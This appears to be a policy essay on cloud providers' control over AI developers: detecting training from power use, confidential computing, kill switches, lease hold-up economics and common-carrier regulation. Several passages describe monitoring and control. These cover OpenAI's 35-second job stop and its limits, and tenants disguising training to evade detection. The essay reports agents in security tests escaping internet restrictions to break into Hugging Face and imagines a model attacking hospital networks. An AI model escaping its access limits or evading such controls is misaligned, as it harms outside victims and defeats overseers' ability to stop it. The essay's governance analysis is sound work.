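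A single power meter for the whole building would be much cheaper. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for a rhythm in a facility's total power use. Chips training a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls together. Inference requests arrive at random and don't normally produce this pattern. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the researchers tracked it with a technique used in sonar and gravitational-wave research.

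When the operator wasn't hiding anything, their method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take only two readings a second. A 1% rate would still produce about three false alarms a day, but combining results over time reduced this to three in 2,000 simulated days. However, all the power data came from a simulation in which one training run accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. Some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of documents, can also produce a rhythm like that of training.

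Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished training from inference would be of limited use in enforcing a cloud provider's usage policy, because a frontier developer's lease normally allows both. Power readings can't show whether a developer is training a model to write medical advice or malicious software, or whether a chatbot is helping a student or a thief. The classifiers would be much more useful for checking a rule about training itself, such as a legal limit on the size of a training run.

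### From eight chips to hundreds of thousands

Neither hardware experiment used more than eight chips at once, while frontier developers rent clusters thousands of times larger. A large training run should be easier to spot. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that training can take a facility from nearly full power to its idle level of 20% to 25% within seconds, then back up just as fast.

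In a bigger cluster, a synchronised training run should also stand out more clearly from interference caused by the chips' own power controls. When chips work in step, their power swings add up, so 100,000 chips produce a swing 100,000 times as large as one chip's. The fluctuations of independent chips partly cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of chips, and 100,000 chips produce about 316 times the fluctuation of one. Kimpson and colleagues apply this reasoning to the power-control interference.

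Mixed workloads at large sites also make detection harder. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) modelled a data centre that runs both training and inference, using records from an academic supercomputer and Microsoft's cloud. In the model, mixing evened out total power demand but left rapid changes. A provider with several tenants would do better to measure each tenant's machines separately, but even a single tenant may run a chatbot, several experiments and a large training run in the same building.

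Classification errors also add up in a large cluster. A cluster of 100,000 chips contains 12,500 eight-chip servers. If all of them were running inference and Rahman and Tajdari's 3% error rate held, their classifier would wrongly flag about 380 servers as training at any moment. A provider could probably dismiss scattered flags, because a frontier training run would trigger flags on thousands of servers at once. A small training run on a few hundred chips would be much harder to distinguish from the errors.

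Heim and colleagues had similar doubts about earlier classifiers, which reached about 95% accuracy. Researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers use. A 5% error rate may also be too high if the provider must report every positive result to a regulator.

Newer training methods also blur the line between training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers or carries out tasks, and the developer uses the results to adjust its weights. A classifier that used data only from the machines generating the answers would probably label the work as inference. A determined tenant can sometimes defeat any of these detection methods by disguising training, though this usually takes extra computing power.

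A provider could probably recognise an undisguised frontier training run, at least from the number of chips working together. The experiments give much less reason for confidence about recognising smaller jobs, and they don't justify cutting off a customer on a classifier's result alone.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing uses hardware protection to stop a machine's owner from reading what a tenant runs on it. On recent Intel and Nvidia hardware, the processor encrypts the tenant's memory with keys the provider never holds. The GPUs start in a protected mode, and the system encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPUs or between GPUs.

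The tenant also needs to know that this protection is switched on. In remote attestation, the hardware measures the software as it starts and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The tenant doesn't need to send its weights or other secrets to the machine until it has checked the signature and confirmed that the measurement matches the software it expected.

How much the protection slows a server depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, tested a server of eight Nvidia B200 chips with and without protection. Inference slowed by only about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but by 30% to 40% with standard software, which makes the processor and GPU wait for each other more than they need to. Training on all eight chips took roughly 10% to 13% longer, and 24% longer with one 8-bit number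 format, because of the time spent encrypting the data that the chips exchange.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a single older chip in Google's cloud. Confidential computing made users wait 22% to 28% longer for an answer to begin. It also slowed the chip, which produced 18% to 21% more text per second without it.

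These results may understate how much protection would slow a frontier training run. On the B200 system, protection blocks the direct route between a GPU's memory and the network, so data travelling between servers has to pass through their main processors. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure that delay, which would matter greatly if thousands of servers had to exchange data every second. In June, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for a computing lease. A 10% loss of speed on a lease that size would waste about $125 million of computing every month. Developers may therefore adopt confidential computing for inference well before they use it to train their largest models.

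If a tenant does adopt confidential computing, a provider that suspects misuse can no longer inspect the machine's memory, even if its contract allows an inspection. It has to rely on network and power records, complaints from outsiders and whatever the tenant chooses to show it. The tenant gains a say in how the provider interprets the rules, because the tenant controls most of the evidence. The provider can still switch the machine off, and it might suspend the tenant sooner if it can't investigate a complaint.

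Attestation could also help the provider by letting a developer prove that it runs an approved monitoring program next to its model, without revealing the model or any prompts. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use similar methods to prove that they ran a particular safety test, but in 2024 developers had not fully validated these methods in commercial use. A contract would have to specify what the developer must prove and who may check it.

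In a managed model service, attestation could protect the developer from the cloud provider that resells its model. Anthropic can't enter the AWS accounts that hold its weights, but it could require proof that AWS had loaded them only into software Anthropic had approved. Both companies would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer. If Amazon offered this protection on its own Trainium chips, it would be both manufacturer and provider, so Anthropic would gain less independence from Amazon.

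### Stopping a building or a single job

A provider can always shut down its own machines, but it often can't stop only the activity it objects to. Heim and colleagues considered it highly feasible for providers to cut off a customer's account, but less feasible to cut off a single model without seeing the customer's code or data.

| Means of stopping | Who controls it | What stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
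| Cutting power | Provider | Everything on the machines |
| Cutting the internet connection | Provider | Chatbots and online agents, but not necessarily training |
| Suspending the account | Provider | Potentially every service in the account |
| Blocking a customer of a managed model service | Provider | That customer's access |
| Ending one research job | AI developer | That job's access to model output |
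| Banning a user | AI developer | That user's access |

Switching off even one server can have wide effects. A server that runs a chatbot handles requests from many people at once, so all of them may lose their answers. In synchronised training, every chip waits for the slowest one before the next step, so one missing server can hold up the whole run until the developer replaces it.

Cutting the internet connection is gentler, but it may not stop training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access. Disconnecting such a cluster wouldn't interrupt the training, though it would immediately cut off a chatbot running on the same connection.

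A developer can act more precisely because it can tell its jobs apart. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, announced in November 2026, that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job receives an identification number, which it sends with every request to a model. The software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The software stores recent permissions so that it can handle the number of requests, and this storage causes the delay of up to 35 seconds.

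The stop applies to the model, not the whole job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the program calling the model may keep running without new output from it. This prevents an AI agent from choosing its next action, but ordinary software that the agent has already started might continue. Cutting the power would stop both. Control Room covers only OpenAI's research systems, and the company has separate tools for withdrawing models from public use.

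According to CIOL, the 35 seconds start when a researcher or a monitoring system tells Control Room to stop the job, so they don't include the time it takes to decide. A provider would probably take longer to decide than the developer, since it has to work out from the outside what its tenant is doing. In a dispute about usage rules, the speed of that decision matters more than whether the switch takes 35 seconds or works instantly.

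The two kinds of switch work best together. Suppose a developer's agents start flooding a real airline's website by mistake. The provider can see which leased machines are sending the traffic, block their connections to the airline, and give the developer the addresses and times. The developer can use these to find the job responsible and end it without interrupting its chatbot or training runs. If the developer doesn't respond within an agreed number of minutes, the provider can shut down the machines. A capacity lease could set out these steps without giving the provider access to any prompts or weights.

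The provider still needs its cruder option of shutting down the machines in case the developer's controls fail. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security tests got around the restrictions on their internet access and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing its frontier models in certain jobs, including research jobs that could execute code. A developer can pause jobs selectively only while its own systems still respond to its commands. If they don't, the provider may be the only company able to stop the machines.

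## Where the comparison with shared networks fails for AI

A cloud provider that can switch off an AI developer's machines can use that threat to demand concessions. How much it can get depends on what each side would lose if the lease ended. Regulators gave customers of railways, telephone companies and electricity grids ways to challenge the owner's rules, mainly because those customers had a lot to lose and often had no other supplier. An AI developer can lose just as much, but it usually has other suppliers, and many of the rules it might break protect people who have no connection with the data centre.

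### Residual control and hold-up

No contract covers every situation. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gives the example of a publisher that orders a fixed number of copies of a book. If the book sells well and the contract doesn't mention a second printing, the owner of the press decides whether to print more. Grossman and Hart call this power residual control and define ownership as having it.

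In the model, two companies each make an investment that their contract can't specify, such as effort spent fitting their work to the other's. Later they learn what the contract left out, and they renegotiate. For example, a publisher and the owner of a printing press might find that their contract doesn't cover extra copies. They still print the copies because both gain, but the press owner gets a larger share of the gain because it can refuse. The publisher expects this and invests less. The economic damage comes from this lower investment, since the larger share only moves money between the companies.

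*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart 2017) describes a power plant built next to a coal mine. Ten years later, the plant's owner finds that high-ash coal is expensive to burn, but the contract doesn't rule it out. High-ash coal is cheaper to produce, so the mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal. Economists call it hold-up when one side exploits the other's cost of leaving. A plant owner who foresees this might build at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport, or might buy the mine.

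AI developers do something similar. Anthropic does extra engineering work to keep Claude running on several kinds of chip. It is also starting to install its own chips in rented buildings, though this may give it less independence than it hopes.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) explains why with the example of a luxury yacht. It treats ownership as the right to exclude others from an asset. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to a rich customer, but only if it is served on this yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain with both the skipper and the customer. An equal three-way split would give him 80, less than he would spend, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, any skipper will do, so the chef splits the 240 only with the customer, gets 120 and learns the cuisine.

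Hart and Moore then consider a yacht whose chef owns the galley and whose skipper owns the hull. Each part is useless without the other, so the customer has to bargain with both owners, and a single owner would work better. A developer that owns its chips but rents the building has the same problem. The landlord can still lock the developer out of the building, though it can't rent the chips to a rival.

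Taking control away from the original owner also reduces that owner's incentive to improve or expand the business. If the power plant buys the coal mine, the mine's manager needs permission to try a new idea and may have to share the gains, so she has less reason to look for one. A cloud provider that lost control of its data centres to a regulator would likewise have less reason to build more.

### A worked example of a threat

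Suppose a developer rents a data centre on these terms. The figures are invented, but the fee is slightly below the $1.25 billion a month that SpaceX disclosed in June for its agreements with Anthropic.

- The developer pays $1 billion a month and earns $1.5 billion from the machines, so it keeps $0.5 billion.
- Either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice, or about three months.
- The developer needs eight months to replace the capacity.
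- The provider needs two months to find another tenant at the same price.

If the provider gives notice, the developer immediately starts looking for other machines and the provider for a new tenant. The developer goes without machines for five months and loses $2.5 billion. The provider loses nothing because it finds a new tenant before the old one leaves. Its threat to give notice is therefore credible, and the developer would pay up to $2.5 billion to stay. If the two companies equally split the gain from continuing, the developer pays $1.25 billion.

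The result changes with the two waiting times.

| | Chips are scarce | New tenants are harder to find | Chips are plentiful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's time to replace capacity | 8 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| Provider's time to find a tenant | 2 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| Developer's loss if the lease ends | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | None |
| Provider's loss if the lease ends | None | $2 billion | $5 billion |
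| Result of an equal split | Developer pays $1.25 billion | Developer pays $0.25 billion | Provider gives up $2.5 billion |

When new tenants are harder to find, the provider would lose $2 billion by ending the lease, so the developer can reasonably ignore a provider that only threatens to end it. Formal notice is harder to ignore, because the lease then ends unless both sides agree to continue, and the developer still has slightly more to lose than the provider. When chips are plentiful, the developer can demand a lower price by threatening to leave.

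The provider could ask for a rule instead of money. It might tell the developer to stop selling a coding tool or to accept the provider's reading of a disputed clause. During a shortage, the developer is better off giving in if doing so costs it less than $2.5 billion.

SpaceX has described its position similarly. It expects to find other uses for the capacity easily, and it told the US securities regulator that either side may use the 90-day notice right "without adverse contractual consequences", according to Cape Fear Advisors. If the developer's profit rose in proportion to the October fee of about $3.1 billion a month, the sums in the example would be roughly three times as large.

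The example leaves out customers who never come back, which would weaken the developer's position. It also leaves out the provider's reputation, which would help the developer because a provider known for pressuring tenants would probably have to offer the next one a lower price or longer notice. Longer notice is also the simplest protection. Each extra month saves the developer $0.5 billion, and with eight months' notice it would lose nothing.

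A fixed-term lease that the provider can't end just by giving notice only partly solves the problem. The provider then needs a breach to end the lease early, but a vague usage rule makes a breach easier to find.

### Other suppliers and other chips

The case for treating the cloud like a utility starts with how concentrated the market is. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, 2025) reports that Amazon takes 29% of cloud revenue, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. It argues that high entry costs, economies of scale and high switching costs keep the market concentrated, as they do in other utilities.

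A frontier developer has more choice than a railway whose only route through the mountains belongs to a rival. When Anthropic ran short of computing capacity in 2026, it rented Colossus 1 from a company that had built it for its own models. The number of suppliers can still overstate that choice, because five providers are no help if all of them have sold their capacity for the next eight months.

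A business can have common-carrier duties without being a monopoly. Yoo (2018), in *Common Carriage's Domain*, notes that taxis, inns and trucks have often had such duties despite having competitors. But according to Sitaraman's *Deplatforming*, a history of how American utilities and carriers have excluded customers, innkeepers could turn a traveller away if the inn was full.

A duty to serve is therefore weakest during a shortage, when a developer needs it most. A developer already using the machines has a better argument for being served than a newcomer, because the provider already has room for it, and that changes only if the provider evicts it.

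The time a developer needs to move also depends on its software. Any company with enough storage can hold a copy of a model's weights, but running the model efficiently takes software that engineers write for a particular kind of chip. This software is an investment like the boiler in Hart's example, which a power plant installs to suit one mine's coal. A developer that moves from Google's TPUs to Nvidia's GPUs may have to rewrite or retune much of its software, then check that the model still works.

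Anthropic has already done much of the work of adapting its software to different chips, so if it changed cloud providers, it would mostly have to wait for free machines. A smaller developer that uses one chip family might also have to rewrite its software. By contrast, after the FCC set technical standards, a customer could plug a registered telephone into any company's network without redesigning it.

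Ramzanali wants a law requiring cloud providers to transfer data for free and adopt open standards, much as a 1996 law let Americans keep their phone numbers when they switched phone companies. That would help a business whose main problem is moving its database, but it would do much less for a frontier developer that can't find enough chips.

### Rules that protect outsiders

Network owners often defended their rules as protecting shared equipment. This reason is weaker when one developer uses a whole data centre, because there are no other customers there to harm. The provider still has its own building and network to protect, but much of its usage policy concerns harm to outsiders, such as victims of fraud or hacking.

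Utilities have long protected outsiders too. According to Sitaraman, telephone companies cut off illegal bookmakers, and banks exclude money launderers. Some legal cases distinguish customers who use a service mainly for crime, such as a bookmaker, from those who do so incidentally, such as a gambler who phones in one bet. By that reasoning, a developer with millions of ordinary users and a few criminals should keep its cloud service, provided it acts against the criminals.

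Carriers also traditionally escaped blame for illegal goods if they didn't know what was in the package. Similarly, a provider under a capacity lease can't normally see what its tenant's model is for. That is a good reason not to blame the provider for its tenant's conduct, and a reason to distrust a cut-off that the provider bases only on its own records.

The comparison is weakest on how to tell whether a rule has been broken. An engineer could measure a telephone's voltage, but a model's answers vary with the question, and experts can disagree about how dangerous a given answer is, as they did over Fable in June. No regulator has an equally simple test for when a provider should stop hosting a model.

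Network regulators also started with a vague standard. Congress told them to require "just and reasonable" conduct, and they spent decades working out what that meant. A reviewer could begin with easier questions, such as what the provider knew and whether it contacted the developer first. The reviewer could also test the provider's own model with the same prompts. If that model gives equally dangerous answers, the provider would struggle to justify cutting off only its rival.

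Facebook's Oversight Board made a narrow decision of this kind in 2021, when it held Facebook to its own rules without first deciding what every platform should allow. Facebook had suspended President Trump's accounts indefinitely after the Capitol riot and referred the case to the board, a panel of outside scholars, jurists and former officials. Sitaraman recounts that the board agreed Trump had broken the rules but objected that they didn't provide for an indefinite suspension. Facebook then changed the suspension to two years and published a policy for similar cases.

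### Rivals, shareholders and sole tenants

The comparison with shared networks works best when the owner competes with its customer. In a 1922 case, a pipeline company accepted oil only in large batches, saying that small ones would mix with other oil and contaminate it. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, noted that the same interests controlled the pipeline and its biggest shipper. Sitaraman reports that the Commission found the company's technical arguments unpersuasive or a pretext.

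A cloud provider that sells its own model has a similar motive. In the worked example, when new tenants are harder to find, the provider loses $2 billion by ending the lease. If some of the developer's customers then switch to the provider's model and bring in $3 billion in profit, the provider gains $1 billion overall. This makes the threat to end the lease credible, even though the machines stand idle for two months.

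A cloud provider is less likely to cut off a developer completely if it owns shares in that developer. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offer price, so each would lose more than $5 billion if a cut-off reduced the share price by 5%. Shareholdings give the developer less protection against a smaller demand, such as a delay to one product, because the share price might hardly move.

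Sitaraman points out that AWS had no social network of its own to favour when it suspended Parler, so the main question was whether the posts were harmful enough to justify the suspension. When a provider suspends an AI developer that competes with it, a reviewer also has to decide whether the provider would have done the same to a non-competitor.

The *Express Cases* (1886) are a difficult precedent for a developer that needs a whole data centre. Express companies carried parcels by rail. They needed much more space than ordinary passengers and sometimes hired an entire carriage. Some railways started their own parcel companies and refused equal service to competitors. Most courts sided with the competitors, but the Supreme Court held that railways had no duty to provide special accommodation.

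Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 covered more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. A provider could argue that nobody has a right to demand a building on that scale. The developer could answer that the building already exists and that the provider has agreed to lease it out. The developer could also point out that the Supreme Court's decision was controversial even at the time.

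Equal treatment is also harder to define for a sole tenant. Yoo describes a federal appeals court ruling that telephone services negotiated to fit a large customer's needs were different products from standard ones, so a difference in price wasn't necessarily discrimination. A provider could make the same argument about almost any lease to a frontier AI developer. The best comparison would be the provider's own AI division, which may use the same kinds of machines and want them at the same time.

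That comparison would be easier if providers published their terms, as telephone companies once did. But Yoo warns that published prices can help competitors coordinate and can stop customers from negotiating discounts. This is a serious concern because only a few companies can supply a frontier developer. The concern applies mainly to prices, so providers could publish their clauses on suspension and review while keeping prices private.

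### Proposals to regulate the cloud as a utility

In the law textbook *Networks, Platforms, and Utilities* (2022), Ricks, Sitaraman and colleagues treat transport, communications, energy and banking as parts of one field. They argue that these industries raise similar problems and that regulators already have tools for them.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) applies those tools to AI. It calls for regulators to set rules in advance, because antitrust lawsuits may come too late. Under its proposal, providers would sell computing capacity as a standard product open to all kinds of uses, much like electricity.

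One tool is structural separation, which would stop the owner of a cloud from also selling AI models that run on it. The Hepburn Act of 1906 similarly barred railways from carrying most goods produced by companies they had a stake in. Regulators can check fairly easily whether a company owns a business the law forbids it to own. Narechania and Sitaraman think equal-treatment rules are harder to enforce, partly because customers may be afraid to report a provider they depend on.

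Separation would remove a provider's motive to harm a rival model, but it wouldn't prevent hold-up. In the worked example, a provider with no AI model of its own can still extract $1.25 billion during a shortage. Narechania and Sitaraman recognise that a separated provider could still choose its customers or charge prohibitive prices, so they suggest also requiring it to serve everyone on equal terms at published prices, and sometimes regulating prices directly.

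These duties could also bind AI developers, since the proposal extends equal access to models and the interfaces customers use to reach them. Anthropic might then have to justify its ban on Chinese-controlled companies to a regulator. If the law let Anthropic challenge AWS's usage policy, Anthropic's customers might be able to use it to challenge Anthropic's policy too.

Ramzanali proposes that Congress require Amazon, Microsoft and Google to sell their cloud businesses. He also favours neutrality rules, which he says often require companies to disclose their policies on refusing service. Such disclosure would help an AI developer contest a cut-off. But he would ban discounts for customers that commit to a minimum spend, which might raise the price of the long leases that developers use to secure chips.

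Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* argues that private companies shouldn't decide alone which information and services people can use. Outside review of suspensions would address this problem more directly than Amazon selling AWS, because the new owner would still write and interpret the usage policy.

The EU may be moving towards utility regulation without calling it that. According to de Streel (2026), EU laws on large technology companies share several core features of public utility regulation, although lawmakers didn't originally design them for that purpose. If the EU names AWS and Azure as gatekeepers, it can impose some utility-style duties on them without deciding whether a cloud provider is a common carrier.

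### Objections to common carriage

Yoo argues that common carriage works best under five conditions. Large leases of AI chips don't meet most of them. Yoo was writing mainly about internet access and mentioned cloud computing only briefly, noting a widespread belief that common carriage would harm it.

| Condition | Large leases of AI chips |
| --- | --- |
| The product is standard | Partly, since the chips are standard but their connections and reliability vary |
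| Owner and user connect in a simple way | Fairly simple in a capacity lease, but not in a managed model service |
| The technology is stable and uniform | No, because there are several chip families and new versions arrive often |
| The network is complete | No, because providers are still building quickly |
| Demand is stable | No, since Anthropic's monthly fee to SpaceX more than doubled between June and October |

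Yoo also argues that equal treatment achieves little unless regulators control prices. Suppose a provider raises the price of a data centre from $1 billion to $2 billion a month for everyone. A rival developer pays the provider an extra $1 billion a month. The provider's own AI division pays the same increase to its cloud division, so the money stays within the company and only the rival is worse off.

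A provider can respond to price controls by reducing quality. Yoo cites research on American cable television, where regulation lowered the price of basic service but companies offered fewer or worse channels, so the quality-adjusted price rose. A cloud provider under a price limit might deliver older chips or slower connections between them.

These objections are strong against price regulation but weaker against rules on suspension. A provider can explain why it cut off a customer even if chips and demand are changing quickly. Some of Yoo's criticism still applies, however, because a provider that can't unfairly suspend a rival might instead deliver the rival's machines late or repair them slowly. When the FCC made AT&T connect competing long-distance companies, those companies complained about similar delays.

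Lawyers also disagree about which companies can be common carriers. Yoo cites court decisions that exclude businesses that decide case by case whether to deal with a customer and on what terms. Sitaraman argues that merely having terms of service does not exempt a company from common-carrier duties, because railways and gas companies had such terms in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and still had to serve the public. A court could accept both arguments and find that a cloud provider must serve customers with ordinary accounts but not those who negotiate capacity leases.

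The label "common carrier" may matter less than either side suggests. Reid (2024) criticises people who use "common carriage" as if the phrase settled the argument, and separates three questions: whether a company is a common carrier, which rules should apply to it, and whether those rules violate the First Amendment. A legislature could require providers to give reasons for a suspension without imposing a full duty to serve. A provider might still object that the law interferes with its free speech, but this argument would be weak if the provider leases out machines and never sees what the model writes.

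### A duty to serve and a dangerous model

A duty to serve could force a provider to host a model it believes is dangerous. Suppose a provider learns that a developer's model is breaking into hospital networks, but the developer insists that its safeguards are working. If the law required the provider to keep running the model until a regulator ruled, the attacks could continue for weeks.

Sitaraman replies that American law has never required companies to serve everyone in all circumstances. Carriers could refuse customers who didn't pay, damaged the service or threatened other people. A streetcar company could remove a drunk passenger who was talking about violence, even if he hadn't yet attacked anyone. But the company couldn't exclude people merely because it disliked them, and carriers generally couldn't exclude competitors for commercial gain. The carrier usually acted first, and the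 customer could then sue.

This answers the objection in principle, but legislators can write the exceptions too narrowly. Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how social media companies remove users and posts. Sitaraman finds that both laws gave the companies less room to exclude harmful users than traditional carriers had. A cloud law with the same fault could produce the result providers fear.

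There is a good case for letting the provider act first in an emergency. Money can make up for at least part of a developer's losses if the provider wrongly stops a safe model, but it may not repair the harm if the provider leaves a model attacking hospitals. But a provider that competes with the developer can invent an emergency to reclaim its chips, so any provider that acts first should have to produce its evidence within days.

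Providers can also impose conditions instead of refusing service. Mastercard planned to stop processing payments for adult websites in 2021 but instead imposed strict requirements, such as resolving complaints about content within seven business days. Similarly, a cloud provider might require a developer to monitor its agents, or might restore a suspended service without internet access at first. These conditions give the provider more power to write rules, so the developer should be able to have them reviewed too.

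### Which safeguards carry over

Notice requirements for shared networks also work well for AI if the rules distinguish commercial decisions from emergencies. A provider that wants its machines back should give roughly as much notice as the developer needs to replace them. A provider that fears immediate harm can suspend service without notice, but shouldn't rent the machines to anyone else or charge for them until someone has reviewed the decision. In the worked example, declaring a false emergency would cost the provider $1 billion a month.

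The practice of publishing reasons can also work for AI. The provider should immediately tell the developer which rule it applied and what evidence it had. It could publish a shorter account later, without details that would help attackers. Requiring an explanation is not unusual, since American electricity customers generally have a right to a hearing before a company cuts them off. In an emergency, the hearing might have to come after the cutoff.

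The equal-treatment rule used for shared networks needs some adjustment for AI, because two frontier developers' leases may have little in common. A provider should apply the same safety rules to its own models as to a tenant's, and be able to show that it did.

An outside adjudicator could work under a private contract, without a new regulator. Hart describes venture capital contracts in which investors gain control if a start-up's results fall below an agreed level, and founders keep more control if it does well. A cloud contract could similarly give the provider temporary control after an event both sides can verify, such as attack traffic leaving the leased machines. An adjudicator with technical staff could then decide whether the danger had passed.

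A duty to accept every customer doesn't carry over to frontier AI, because a full data centre can't take another large tenant without removing one. Regulators would have difficulty setting prices while the technology and demand change so quickly. The telephone system's technical standards don't carry over either, because nobody can yet certify how a model will behave by testing it once before it goes into service. An adjudicator would have to examine the evidence for each cut-off, possibly while the developer's machines are switched off.
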